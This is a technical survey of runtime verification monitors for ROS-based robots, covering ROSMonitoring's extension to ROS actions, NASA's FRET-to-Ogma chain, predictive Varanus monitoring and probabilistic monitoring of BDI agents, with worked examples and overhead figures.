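*ROSRV* (2014), by Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, describes an early monitor of this kind. The monitor protected the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle, from its own paintball gun. Without it, any node could publish on any topic, and nothing in ROS or in the vehicle's software prevented the LandShark from shooting itself.

The first generation of ROS has a central node, the Master, which gives subscribers the addresses of publishers. ROSRV places its own node, RVMaster, in front of the Master. When a subscriber requests a publisher's address, RVMaster returns the address of a monitor instead, so the messages pass through that monitor.

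The gun's monitor reads the tilt of the turret from one topic and stores whether it is above −0.45, the limit for a safe shot. When a trigger message arrives on another topic, the monitor drops it unless the stored value is safe. The value starts as unsafe, so the gun cannot fire before the first reading. However, the monitor checks only the turret's position, so a moving turret can pass the limit between the last reading and the shot.

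With more than ten nodes, monitoring added a few milliseconds of delay to messages. All monitors ran in a single process, which Huang and colleagues warned could become a bottleneck on larger systems.

ROSRV also worked with only one release of ROS, which lost support in 2014. Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for developing *ROSMonitoring* (2020). It leaves the Master unchanged and reroutes messages by renaming channels. The first version covered only topics. Version 2.0, by Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues, added services and a way to order messages from different topics. In 2026, Paltrinieri and Ferrando extended the tool to ROS actions, which robots commonly use for driving, moving an arm and inspecting equipment.

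### Generator, monitor and oracle

ROSMonitoring has three parts. The first, the generator, runs before the robot starts and reads a configuration file in which the developer lists the channels to monitor and the nodes that use them. In Ferrando and colleagues' introductory example, a node called *talker* publishes "hello" on the topic *chatter*, and a node called *listener* subscribes to it. The generator adds one line to the talker's launch file so that the talker publishes on *chatter_mon* instead, which disconnects it from the listener. The generator then writes the program for the second part, a monitor that subscribes to *chatter_mon* and publishes on *chatter*.

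The third part is the oracle, a separate program that evaluates the property. When the monitor filters messages, each one takes the following path:

1. The monitor converts the message to JSON, a common text format for data, and sends it to the oracle over a network connection.
2. The oracle updates its evaluation of the property and returns a verdict.
3. If the verdict is positive, the monitor publishes the message on the original channel.
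4. If not, the monitor withholds the message. It can also publish a warning that contains the message, the violated property and the time.

The oracle only has to read JSON and return verdicts, so developers can choose which language to write properties in. The 2020 version came with two oracles, one for a language that describes patterns of events and one for several temporal logics, including LTL.

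A monitor can also just log events for the oracle to check afterwards. The monitor then only subscribes to the original topic, so the generator doesn't need to rename anything and no message waits for a verdict.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the filter on a simulation of Curiosity, NASA's Mars rover. To keep the rover from rolling over, their property limits the commanded speed to 10 in turns and 15 in a straight line, in the simulation's own units. The monitor drops any faster command. A ROS action controlled the wheels, and the tool could not yet monitor actions. The researchers therefore intercepted the operator's commands one step earlier, on the topic that carried them to the client node. A node that sent a goal directly to the wheels would have bypassed the check.

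Any monitor that relies on renaming has the same weakness, because the generator renames channels only for the nodes in the configuration file. If a developer later adds a second talker and forgets to list it, its messages go straight to *chatter*. ROSRV was harder to bypass because every node had to register through RVMaster, but ROS 2 has no Master for a tool to replace.

In other tools, a node requests a verdict from the monitor. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe one such tool, which they flew on a six-rotor drone, in *A ROS Adapter for RTLola* (2025). A learned detector looked for people, represented by mannequins, near the landing site. For each detection, the detector's node called the monitor as a service, and the monitor checked whether the drone's laser scanner had recently found an object in the same place. This needs no rerouting, but it protects the robot only if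 the node acts on the answer. The adapter is written in Rust, which its developers prefer for safety and speed to the Python of ROSMonitoring 2.0. It handles topics and services but not ROS actions. Paltrinieri and Ferrando know of no earlier tool, including the NASA tools that generate monitors from written requirements, that monitors a ROS action as a unit.

### Why dropping a message does not stop a ROS action

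A ROS action uses three services and two topics to carry the messages about a goal. *Actions* (Biggs, Perron and Loretz, 2019) describes the states of a goal in the ROS 2 design. An accepted goal waits, then executes, and ends as succeeded, aborted or cancelled, while a rejected goal enters none of these states. If the server agrees to cancel a goal, it first puts the goal into a "canceling" state, which leaves time for clean-up.

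If a monitor simply drops a goal request, the client waits for a reply that never comes. If it drops the server's acceptance, the robot sets off while the client is still waiting.

Version 2.0 could place a separate monitor on each of the five channels, but a monitor on the feedback topic could not match a message to its goal request and had no rule for stopping that goal. In the extension, the developer declares the ROS action once, and the generator sets up all five channels. The monitor labels every event with its step in the sequence and the goal's identifier. It also keeps a list of active goals, adding each one after the server has accepted it and the oracle has allowed the acceptance.

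What the monitor does about a violation depends on the message that causes it:

| Violating message | Reaction of the monitor | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal request | Does not forward it and replies "not accepted" | The task never starts |
| Server's acceptance | Requests cancellation and replies "not accepted" | The task may already have begun |
| Feedback or status | Requests cancellation and withholds the message | The task stops if the server agrees |
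| Result request | Does not forward it and replies "status unknown" | None, the task continues |
| Result | Replaces it with "aborted" | None, the task is over |
| Cancellation request | Does not forward it and replies "rejected" | None, the task continues |
| Reply to a cancellation | Requests cancellation again and replies "rejected" | The task stops if the server agrees |

Only the first reaction reliably prevents the task. From the second row on, the goal has already reached the server, and the monitor can only request a cancellation. Biggs and colleagues let the server reject the request, and the ROS definition of the cancellation service has separate codes for a rejection, an unknown goal and a goal that has already ended. Even if the server accepts the request, it may need time to stop an arm.

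In the second row, the monitor waits for the cancellation call to finish and then reports to the client that the server did not accept the goal. If the server refused to cancel, the robot still carries out a task that the client treats as rejected.

Some of the other replies also differ from what happened on the robot. ROS 2's *action_msgs/msg/GoalStatus Message* defines "aborted" as the status of a goal that the server ended without an external request. A client that receives this status in place of a violating result may repeat a task that the robot has already completed. In the last row, the client receives a reply that its cancellation failed, although the server may be carrying it out.

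In the sixth row, a monitor can block a stop command. This can be appropriate, for instance if an arm must not let go of a load halfway. But an operator who cancels a drive in an emergency uses the same service, so developers have to make sure that no property forbids the cancellation.

In ROS 2, the reply to a goal request contains only whether the server accepted the goal and when, so the client cannot tell whether the monitor or the server rejected it. The monitor publishes the violation separately as an error message, and a client that needs the reason to choose a fallback has to subscribe to those messages.

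### The Husky and its arm

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the extension on a simulated Husky A200, a wheeled base, with a Kinova arm and gripper. Two standard ROS packages control the robot: Nav2 drives the base, and MoveIt 2 plans the arm's movements and sends them to a controller. Nav2 does not check whether the arm is folded in, and MoveIt 2 does not check whether the base is moving. Unless a developer changes one of the packages, something outside them has to enforce any rule that involves both the arm and the base.

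The arm has two poses in which the robot may drive. In the STOWED pose it is folded close to the body. In the CARRY pose it is also compact, and it holds an object where it does not block the laser scanner. The monitor enforces three properties:

- P1: G (*nav_request* → (*arm_stowed* or *arm_carry*)). The robot may start to drive only if the arm is in one of the two poses.
- P2: G (*arm_request* → not *navigation_active*). No new arm movement may start during a drive.
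- P3: G (*gripper_open_request* → not *navigation_active*). The gripper may not start to open during a drive.

The three requests are true only at the event when they arrive. The oracle computes the arm's pose from its joint positions. It sets *navigation_active* to true when Nav2 accepts a goal and to false when Nav2 reports that the goal has ended. To do this, it must link the acceptance, which arrives over a service, with a later message on the status topic.

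In the first scenario, the arm is stowed and Nav2 receives a goal five metres away. P1 holds, so the monitor forwards the request. During the drive, the test program sends MoveIt 2 a request to move the arm to a third pose, READY. MoveIt 2 plans the movement, but the monitor rejects the goal before it reaches the controller, so the arm stays stowed. Without the monitor, the arm unfolds while the robot is driving.

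In the second scenario, the robot picks up a box, moves the arm to CARRY and starts another five-metre drive. After two metres, the test program sends a request to open the gripper. The monitor keeps the gripper closed, whereas without it the robot drops the box.

The drive continues in both scenarios, because the monitor rejects only the new goal. The monitor would permit the rejected movement once the drive is over, but another node has to request it again.

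A violation of a G formula is permanent, so the monitor can keep working after a rejection only if the bad request never enters the trace. In the Husky study, ROSMonitoring tests the part inside the G against the current request and the stored state before forwarding the request. If the test fails, ROSMonitoring keeps the goal from reaching its server and checks the next request afresh.

Both scenarios begin with a drive that P1 permits, and neither includes one that P1 should prevent, such as a drive with the arm extended. Paltrinieri and Ferrando note that a dedicated controller could enforce the same three rules. With ROSMonitoring, the developer writes the formulas and the function that derives their predicates from messages, and the tool handles the interception.

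### When the arm starts first

In the first scenario, the drive starts before the arm, but the formulas give a different result if the arm starts first. Suppose the controller accepts a movement from STOWED to READY and a navigation request arrives a moment later, when the joints have hardly moved.

| Event | Arm pose | *navigation_active* | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request to move the arm | STOWED | false | holds, no navigation request | holds, no drive is active |
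| 2. Controller accepts | STOWED | false | holds, no navigation request | holds, no arm request |
| 3. Request to drive | STOWED | false | holds, the arm is stowed | holds, no arm request |
| 4. Nav2 accepts | STOWED | true | holds, no navigation request | holds, no arm request |
| 5. Arm unfolds during the drive | between poses | true | holds, no navigation request | holds, no arm request |

P3 holds throughout because there is no request to open the gripper, and all three properties are satisfied. The monitor forwards both requests, and the robot drives while its arm unfolds, as it did in the first scenario without a monitor.

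This is because each formula is an implication with a request on its left side, so it is true at any event without that request, whatever the robot is doing. P1 checks the arm's pose only at the start of the drive, and P2 checks for a drive only at the start of the arm movement. The LandShark's monitor had the same gap with a turning turret. On the Husky, the gap lasts from the first event until the joints leave the range that counts as STOWED. It opens again if the arm passes through the CARRY pose on its way to another pose.

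A fourth property closes it:

P4: G (*nav_request* → not *arm_active*)

The predicate *arm_active* is true while an arm movement is in progress. The monitor already receives the acceptance and status of every goal on the channels it covers, so the oracle can derive *arm_active* the same way it derives *navigation_active*. At event 3, *arm_active* is true, so the monitor rejects the drive before it starts.

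Both *arm_active* and *navigation_active* should become true when the monitor forwards the corresponding request, and false again when the server rejects the goal or reports that it has ended. If *arm_active* becomes true only when the controller accepts the goal, a navigation request can still get past the monitor between events 1 and 2. P2 has the same problem with *navigation_active*, because an arm request can arrive after the monitor has forwarded a navigation request and before Nav2 has accepted it.

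With these definitions, P2 and P4 together prevent the robot from driving and moving its arm at the same time. For both tasks to be in progress, the monitor would have had to forward the second request while the first task counted as active, when P2 or P4 required it to reject that request. This assumes that one monitor handles both ROS actions and receives every request, and that when a goal is reported as ended, the corresponding part of the robot has stopped.

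The gripper needs a matching rule because P3 would not prevent it from beginning to open in the CARRY pose just before a drive starts. The added property is G (*nav_request* → not *gripper_opening*).

An alternative formula requires the arm to be in a safe pose for the whole drive: G (*navigation_active* → (*arm_stowed* or *arm_carry*)). It describes the dangerous state directly and covers an arm that moves without any request, for example after a fault. But the first violation comes at event 5, when a joint reading shows the arm already out of position. Withholding that reading would not fold the arm back in, so the monitor would have to cancel the drive, and the robot would need some distance to stop. The formula is useful as a backup to P4.

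Because of P4, the client's developer also has to write a fallback that stows the arm. If the client only retries the rejected drive request, the request will never succeed. P4 stops blocking it once the arm reaches READY, but P1 then blocks it because READY is not a safe pose for driving.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan to address related cases. In one, a ROS action satisfies the properties when it starts but leads to a violation later, which the monitor would have to predict. In another, the gripper still holds a fixed handle after the grasping task has ended. Because no arm movement is active, P4 lets the robot drive, and P1 prevents this only if the arm is not in one of its two safe poses. They suggest combining the monitor with a state machine that tracks the robot's condition and could record that the gripper is attached to something.

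### What the monitor costs

To measure overhead, Paltrinieri and Ferrando replaced the robot with a server that computes Fibonacci numbers. Each goal is a request for a sequence of a certain length. The server publishes the growing sequence as feedback after each new number and returns the whole sequence at the end. The researchers varied the number of client-server pairs from 1 to 20, the goals per pair from 1 to 20 and the sequence length from 2 to 20. They ran each of the resulting 7,600 conditions five times with the monitor and five times without.

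The monitor slowed runs by a median factor of 6.52 and added a median of 0.885 seconds per run. At the largest setting, with 400 goals, it increased the run time from 0.877 to 8.766 seconds.

With a single client-server pair, monitoring added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per ROS action. The total overhead grew in proportion to the number of goals, so the monitor does not slow down over time. Across all conditions, the median overhead per ROS action rose from 5.45 milliseconds for sequences of length 2 to 16.80 milliseconds for length 20, because longer sequences produce more and larger messages, and the monitor waits for the oracle after each one. Spreading the same goals over more pairs also slowed monitored runs, by up to 17 per cent at the median.

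The slowdown is the monitored time divided by the original time, or

slowdown = 1 + added time / original time.

At the largest setting, a Fibonacci goal takes about 2.2 milliseconds without the monitor. The monitor adds about 19.7 milliseconds, so the goal takes about 10 times as long. The same delay would make a one-minute navigation goal 0.03 per cent longer.

A real drive also produces more feedback than a short Fibonacci sequence. As the sequence grows from 2 to 20 numbers, the benchmark's overhead rises by about 11 milliseconds, or 0.6 milliseconds per additional number. If Nav2 sends feedback ten times a second, one minute of driving produces 600 messages and about 0.4 seconds of extra processing, which is under 1 per cent of the minute. Most of that processing would not delay the robot, which keeps driving while the monitor handles the feedback.

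Such ratios can be misleading when the absolute times are small. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that another tool, RoboSC, which generates supervisory nodes for ROS, lengthens a control cycle by about 957 per cent, but this is only 33.5 microseconds.

Luckcuck and colleagues used ROSMonitoring on a simulated rover in a nuclear store. A BDI agent sends the rover from waypoint to waypoint, and the rover returns to the door for decontamination when it detects dangerous radiation at the seventh waypoint. The agent had to publish some of its beliefs on a ROS topic because the monitors could not otherwise observe them. The average time to complete the route over 30 runs was almost the same with and without monitors.

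Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher (2022), in *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, also found almost no overhead in a simulated nuclear inspection, regardless of how many waypoints the rover visited. Their monitor checks for faults and attacks, such as a rover staying too long in a contaminated area. In one example, the rover measures high radiation at 16.1 seconds and should leave within ten seconds. The monitor evaluates this property only when it receives an event, so it reports the fault at 30.2 seconds, when the next movement command arrives, four seconds after the deadline. If the rover had stayed there and received no further command, the monitor would not have reported the fault.

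The monitors in both inspection studies only observed. Luckcuck and colleagues say that the low overhead applies as long as ROSMonitoring detects failures and does not enforce correctness. Unlike in the Fibonacci benchmark, nothing in these studies waited for a verdict, and the tasks lasted far longer than a few milliseconds.

In the 2020 study's stress test, Ferrando and colleagues placed monitors between ten nodes that exchanged messages on ten topics, and each message had to wait for the oracle. This slowed the system little until messages arrived faster than the monitors and oracle could process them. At 1,000 messages per second, the monitors made practically no difference. At 5,000, a single monitor made the system almost four times slower, while ten monitors, one per topic, added only about 9 per cent overhead. At 10,000, even ten monitors could not keep up.

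For a moving robot, the delay of a single message can matter more than the length of the mission. At 1,000 messages per second, the monitors held each message for less than a millisecond, but at 5,000 the delay could reach several seconds. A robot travelling at half a metre per second would move one centimetre before receiving a stop command delayed by 20 milliseconds, and two metres if the delay were four seconds. Safe-ROS, another project, intercepts the velocity commands themselves, so a delay there would affect every correction to the robot's motion.

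### Simultaneous goals and other untested cases

The Fibonacci benchmark used an oracle that approves everything, so it measures the overhead of interception but not of evaluating a property, and the monitor never had to intervene. In the Husky scenarios, the monitor intervened only by rejecting a goal request. Paltrinieri and Ferrando report no tests of the reactions that depend on cancellation, which are also the ones the server can refuse. They list cancellation, late feedback, server failures and concurrent goals for further experiments.

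Concurrent goals matter most for a robot like the Husky. In the benchmark, the client waited for each result before sending the next goal, even with 20 client-server pairs. On the Husky, the monitor rejected the second goal each time, so the arm and the base never had active goals at the same time. A robot with two arms, or one that may move a camera while it drives, would routinely have several active goals.

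All channels of one monitor share a single connection to the oracle, and only one message can use it at a time. The oracle therefore receives events in a single order, which the argument for P2 and P4 relies on, but a cancellation for the arm may have to wait behind queued navigation feedback. Separate monitors for the base and the arm would shorten the queue, as in the 2020 stress test, but their oracles would have to share state to check a rule that involves both. Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan to rewrite the monitor in C++ with a built-in oracle, which may make each exchange faster but would not by itself remove the queue.

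## Monitors generated from written requirements and design models

The Husky's monitor enforced its three formulas correctly, but those formulas allowed the robot to drive while its arm was unfolding. A monitor is only as good as the property it checks, and most properties start as English sentences or parts of a design document. NASA's tools automatically translate requirements written in restricted English into monitors. Other tools reuse models built for design-time verification. With such a model, a monitor can also warn of a violation before it appears in the trace.

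### From an English sentence to a ROS 2 node

NASA's chain has three open-source tools. Engineers write requirements in FRET (the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), Copilot produces the monitor code, and Ogma connects the two. *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) follows one requirement through the chain. If an aircraft in flight slows to below 100 metres per second, the autopilot must return it to at least that speed within ten seconds to prevent a stall, a sudden loss of lift.

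The engineer first rewrites the requirement in FRETish, a restricted form of English with fixed fields:

| Field | Stall requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | in flight mode | When the requirement applies |
| Condition | if airspeed < 100 | What triggers it |
| Component | the aircraft | What has to meet it |
| Timing | within 10 seconds | When the response is due |
| Response | satisfy airspeed >= 100 | What must be true |

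The word "shall" goes between the component and the timing. Scope, condition and timing are optional. The engineer also has to define "flight", which in this example means an altitude above zero. FRET displays a diagram of the requirement's meaning and has a simulator, so the engineer can compare that meaning with what they intended.

The tools then do the following:

1. FRET translates the requirement into past-time temporal logic. Unlike F and G, past-time operators refer to earlier events, so a monitor can evaluate the formula at each step from what it has already observed. The full formula runs to several lines. In simplified form, its core is: if the airspeed dropped below 100 exactly ten steps ago, it has been at least 100 at some step since.
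2. Ogma converts the formula into a Copilot program. The formula becomes a stream of true and false values, one per step, and Ogma attaches a handler, a function that the monitor calls when the value is false.
3. Copilot compiles the program to C. The code has no loops, recursive calls or dynamic memory allocation, so it runs in predictable time and memory. The surrounding program writes the latest sensor values into variables and calls the monitor's `step` function.
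4. Ogma wraps the C code in a ROS 2 node, an addition that Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, describe. For the stall requirement, the node would subscribe to one topic for airspeed and one for altitude. It publishes violations on a separate topic for each requirement, and a second node writes them to the robot's log.

Unlike a ROSMonitoring filter, the generated node cannot withhold a message. Space ROS, a version of ROS for space missions, recommends Ogma but lets the user decide how to respond to a violation.

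To demonstrate the monitor, Perez and colleagues connected the C code to the flight simulator X-Plane. They raised the nose until the aircraft lost speed and stalled. After ten seconds below the threshold, the monitor reported a violation, and it kept reporting one after the aircraft had recovered. This is correct for a safety property, whose violation is permanent, but the pilot would get no separate warning of a second stall.

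They also generated monitors for two of Lockheed Martin's published challenge problems, which are industrial control models with written requirements. A testing tool fed random inputs to the control code while the monitors ran. It found inputs that made the code violate some of the requirements, in agreement with earlier model checking, and took only seconds in cases where the model checkers had run out of time. The ROS 2 paper uses the example of a drone whose motors draw too much current in high wind, and reports no trial on a robot.

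The change log of NASA's *ogma-cli* (2026) lists the ROS 2 generator as a new feature in January 2023 and a generator for F', NASA's framework for spaceflight software, two months later. Violation messages were empty in 2022 and signaled only that a violation had occurred, but since March 2025 handlers can also receive data. Ogma now accepts state diagrams and spreadsheets as input, and can generate a package for testing the ROS 2 monitor. Since March 2026 it also reports whether a set of requirements is consistent. This check can reveal requirements that contradict each other, but not a wrong requirement that is consistent with the rest.

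### A correct monitor for the wrong property

*A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) defines the meaning of FRETish mathematically and gives a computer-checked proof that a trace meets a requirement exactly when it satisfies the formula that FRET generates. The proof is a good reason to trust FRET's translation, but it does not cover whether the engineer chose the right FRETish sentence.

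The stall requirement has this kind of gap. Suppose the aircraft is 60 metres above the ground when its speed drops, it then sinks at 10 metres per second, and the monitor takes one step per second.

| Second | Altitude | Airspeed | In flight mode | Stall requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 98 | yes | triggered, recovery due by second 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 94 | yes | no violation |
| 5 | 10 | 91 | yes | no violation |
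| 6 | 0 | 90 | no | no violation, scope has ended |

The aircraft hits the ground four seconds before the deadline. Its altitude is now zero, so it is no longer in flight mode and the requirement's scope has ended. Under Conrad and colleagues' definition, "within 10 seconds" requires nothing if the scope ends before the ten seconds are over. The monitor therefore never reports a violation, which is correct for the requirement as written. A second requirement with a shorter deadline at low altitude would leave fewer such crashes unreported.

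An aircraft high above the ground can also satisfy the requirement while flying too slowly most of the time, because the response has to hold only once. Its speed can stay below 100 for ten seconds, reach 100 for one second and drop again. Each drop starts a new ten-second period, so the aircraft can spend ten out of every eleven seconds below the threshold without a violation. The engineer could prevent this by also requiring the speed to stay at or above 100 for a minimum time after it recovers.

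Omitting one word from a requirement can also change the property it specifies. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) includes the inspection rover requirement "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". Without "always", the sentence is still valid FRETish, but FRET treats missing timing as "eventually". The first reading above zero then satisfies the requirement, so the monitor reports no violation when the battery runs out.

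The ROS 2 node can introduce a timing error even if the FRETish sentence is right. FRETish counts time in steps, so "within 10 seconds" becomes ten steps in the formula. The node described in 2022 re-runs all its monitors whenever a message arrives on any of its input topics. If airspeed arrives 20 times a second and altitude 10 times, the monitor takes 30 steps per second, and the aircraft has a third of a second to recover instead of ten seconds. Perez and colleagues list evaluation on a fixed clock as future work, which would let the engineer make one step last one second.

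The list that connects variables to topics can also contain mistakes. If a variable is missing from the list, NASA's *Ogma* creates no subscription for it and gives no warning, according to the tool's instructions. The instructions also describe an option to have an external program, such as a language model, translate the requirements. Ogma does not guarantee that this translation is correct, even if it converts to Copilot without an error, and Conrad and colleagues' proof does not apply to it.

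Running the monitors can help engineers find such mistakes. Farrell and colleagues used FRET in four projects: an aircraft engine controller, a lung ventilator, the inspection rover, and a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit. (Safe-ROS, which intercepts velocity commands, also uses FRET.) For the arm, they wrote 20 requirements and translated them by hand into ROSMonitoring monitors, which they ran in simulation and on a physical test bed. The monitors exposed errors in the requirements, which the researchers then corrected. A false alarm draws attention to the requirement behind it, but it would be much easier to miss a monitor's failure to raise an alarm, as with the stall monitor after a crash.

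### Predicting the verdict with a design model

Engineers who verified a robot at design time already have a formal description of how it should behave. Luckcuck, Ferrando and Faruq (2026), in *Varanus*, use that description directly as the monitor's specification. Their tool reads models in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a language that describes a system by the events it can perform and their order. A very small CSP model of the rover in a nuclear store could look like this:

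```
ROVER   = move -> READING
READING = green -> complete -> STOP
       [] red -> return -> abort -> STOP
```

An arrow means "and then", the brackets separate alternatives, and `STOP` means that no further events follow. The rover moves to a waypoint and measures the radiation. If the reading is green, it completes the mission. If it is red, it returns to the entrance and aborts.

Varanus tracks the rover's current state in the model and accepts an event if the model allows that event in that state. Otherwise, it rejects the trace. After `red`, for example, it accepts `return` but not `complete`. Building the monitor takes time roughly proportional to the size of the model, and checking an event takes roughly constant time. However, Varanus can reject a wrong event only after the rover has performed it.

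*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) adds a second stage that uses the same model to look ahead. An ordinary LTL monitor reaches a verdict only when every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property or every one violates it. The predictive monitor checks only the continuations that the model allows, so it can reach a verdict earlier.

The tool works as follows:

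1. It expands the CSP model into a finite set of states and transitions. If the model can stop in a state, the tool adds an endless series of "skip" steps there to make the trace infinite.
2. It combines this automaton with one that accepts the traces satisfying the formula *φ*, and separately with one for not *φ*.
3. Varanus checks each new event. If the model does not allow it, the verdict is "rejected", and prediction ends because its assumptions no longer hold.
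4. If the event is allowed, the monitor updates both combinations. When no continuation remains that violates *φ*, the verdict is "satisfied". When none remains that satisfies it, the verdict is "violated". In all other cases, it is "not yet known".

In the small model, F *complete* is undecided after `move`. After `red`, the only continuation is `return` followed by `abort`, so the monitor returns "violated" for F *complete* and "satisfied" for F *abort*. Without a model, both verdicts would still be "not yet known". An ordinary monitor could never refute F *complete* because it is a liveness property. The model makes refutation possible by ruling out the continuations in which the mission still succeeds.

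Ferrando and colleagues tested the tool on a larger rover model with five waypoints and green, orange and red readings. The last column of this selection gives the event that marks the mission's outcome, either completion or abort.

| Mission | Property | Verdict | Verdict at event | Explicit at event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only green readings | Mission completes | satisfied | 25 | 25 |
| Only green readings | Rover visits all five waypoints | satisfied | 17 | 25 |
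| Red reading | Mission completes | violated | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading | High radiation leads to an abort | satisfied | 10 | 11 |
| Orange reading | Mission completes | violated | 13 | 15 |

Prediction contributes little to the largest gain, eight events for visiting all waypoints. The property only requires each of the five moves to happen eventually, so an ordinary LTL monitor would also return "satisfied" at the last of those moves. The two-event gain after a high reading does depend on the model, and it lets an operator learn during the rover's return trip that the mission cannot succeed.

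The abort property has the form G (*high* → F *abort*). An ordinary monitor can never reach a verdict on a property of this form, but a monitor that also uses a model can. If every run of the model satisfied the property, the verdict would be "satisfied" before the rover moved. The verdict came only at event 10, which by the tool's definition implies that the model contains at least one run with a high reading and no later abort. Prediction is most informative for properties like this one, which hold in only some runs of the model.

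Over 27 runs with the rover, monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event on average, nearly all of it for prediction. A separate benchmark used artificial models with many connections between states:

| States in the model | Preparation | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 50 | 1.8 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 100 | 25 seconds | 65 milliseconds |
| 200 | 6.5 minutes | 0.7 seconds |

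Doubling the model from 100 to 200 states makes each event take about 11 times as long to process, while trace length hardly matters. A delay of 0.7 seconds is tolerable if events are minutes apart, as they may be when a rover drives between waypoints, but if they arrive several times a second, the monitor falls behind and the warning can come too late. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the delay to their current implementation and suggest a faster one for the predictive stage. The tool does not intervene yet, and they list enforcement based on negative verdicts as future work.

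### When the rover departs from its model

An early verdict can be wrong if the model doesn't match the real rover. Suppose that, after writing the small CSP model, the engineers made the rover measure again after a red reading in case the sensor was faulty. At the first red reading, the monitor returns "violated" for F *complete*. When the rover measures again, Varanus rejects the trace, which alerts the operator that the prediction was unfounded. The second reading is green, and the rover completes its mission. An operator who cancelled the mission at the first verdict would have done so unnecessarily.

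A false "satisfied" is more dangerous. Suppose instead that a wheel jams after the red reading, and the rover is stuck in the radiation and will never reach the entrance. The monitor has already returned "satisfied" for F *abort*, since the model allows no other ending. Varanus does not reject the trace, because the rover has only stopped performing events, and every beginning of a permitted trace is itself permitted. The verdict stays "satisfied" while the rover is stuck.

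Adding the jam to the model would correct the second verdict. After `red`, the model would then allow both an abort and an endless wait, and F *abort* would remain "not yet known" until the rover reported that it had aborted. This is safer, but it removes the early verdict. The more failures engineers include in a model, the fewer outcomes are inevitable. A deadline for the return would help, provided that the monitor has a clock and can check the deadline without waiting for the next event.

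### The probability that a BDI agent will succeed

A model can also include how likely each outcome is, so that a rare failure counts less than a common one. Farrell, Ferrando and Xu (2025) propose this in *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* for agents whose actions may fail, for example because a motor is imprecise. A BDI agent chooses its plans while it runs, so a probability computed before the mission soon goes out of date.

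At design time, engineers describe the agent in a probabilistic modelling language, and a tool explores all the agent's possible behaviours. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. Building the chain takes a lot of computation but happens only once. During the mission, a monitor reads the agent's log, matches the entries to events in the model and updates the chain to reflect the agent's progress. A probabilistic model checker then computes the probability of success from that point.

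Suppose the rover needs three successful drives to reach a barrel, and its battery is enough for five attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and a failed one uses just as much charge. If *p*(*d*, *a*) is the probability of success with *d* drives still needed and *a* attempts left, then

*p*(*d*, *a*) = 0.8 · *p*(*d* − 1, *a* − 1) + 0.2 · *p*(*d*, *a* − 1),

where *p* is 1 if no more drives are needed and 0 if there are fewer attempts left than drives.

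| Latest event | Drives needed | Attempts left | Probability of success | F *done*, LTL monitor without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 94% | not yet known |
| Drive fails | 3 | 4 | 82% | not yet known |
| Drive fails | 3 | 3 | 51% | not yet known |
| Drive succeeds | 2 | 2 | 64% | not yet known |
| Drive fails | 2 | 1 | 0% | not yet known |

The ordinary monitor's verdict never changes. A predictive monitor with the same model but without probabilities would return "violated" only in the last row, when success is impossible and the battery is almost empty. The falling probability gives a warning two events earlier, after the second failure, when the rover still has enough charge for three attempts. An operator could use that charge to bring the rover back.

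The agent's own decisions also change the probability. If at the start it chooses a detour with four drives, its chance of success falls from 94 to 74 per cent before anything has gone wrong. The agent could use these probabilities to compare plans before committing to one, whereas a yes/no monitor would treat both routes as possible.

A monitor that predicts probabilities needs a threshold for intervening. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor for agents based on large language models that intervenes when the predicted probability of remaining safe is below a limit *θ*, so a higher limit makes the monitor stricter. The same rule could apply to the rover's probability of success.

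With a limit of 0.7, the monitor would cancel about 104 of every 1,000 rover missions. About 43 of those would have failed, but the other 61 would have succeeded. Another 15 missions would fail without the probability dropping below 0.7 in time. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much worse a stranded rover is than a cancelled inspection. No limit avoids this trade-off, because the probability describes many missions as a group and cannot identify which will fail.

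The figures also depend on the assumed success rate. If the rover's wheels slip and each drive succeeds with probability 0.6 rather than 0.8, the chance of success at the start is 68 per cent instead of 94, and after two failures it is 22 per cent instead of 51. Updating the chain with the rover's progress would not correct this, because the monitor would record both failed drives but still use 0.8 for the next one, unless the developer also had it estimate the rate from the log.

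Farrell and colleagues describe the run-time overhead as negligible and report significant progress on an implementation. Their extended abstract contains no measurements, and they were still analysing efficiency and scalability when they published it. The design-time model is the most likely obstacle to scaling, because a BDI agent can switch between several intentions. Three independent intentions with ten steps each have 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible combinations of positions, without counting beliefs or failures.

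*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents monitors that can give more than a "not yet known" verdict even when the system's transition probabilities are unknown. The system must behave like a finite Markov chain, but the chain's size can also be unknown. At every step, the monitor returns "true" or "false" with a level of confidence, and it may change its verdict later. The confidence is not a probability of success, because calculating one would require an assumption about how likely each possible chain is. The method needs only a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can occur. For a rover, an engineer would not have to know how often a wheel jams, only a minimum probability for a jam if one is possible.

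## SOTER: switching a drone to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance, a form of runtime enforcement, keeps a second controller ready to act on an early warning. A capable but unverified controller flies the drone, a simpler verified controller stands by, and a decision module chooses which of them commands the motors. A shield computed from a game has to replace each bad command, whereas the decision module gives the verified controller full control until the drone is out of danger.

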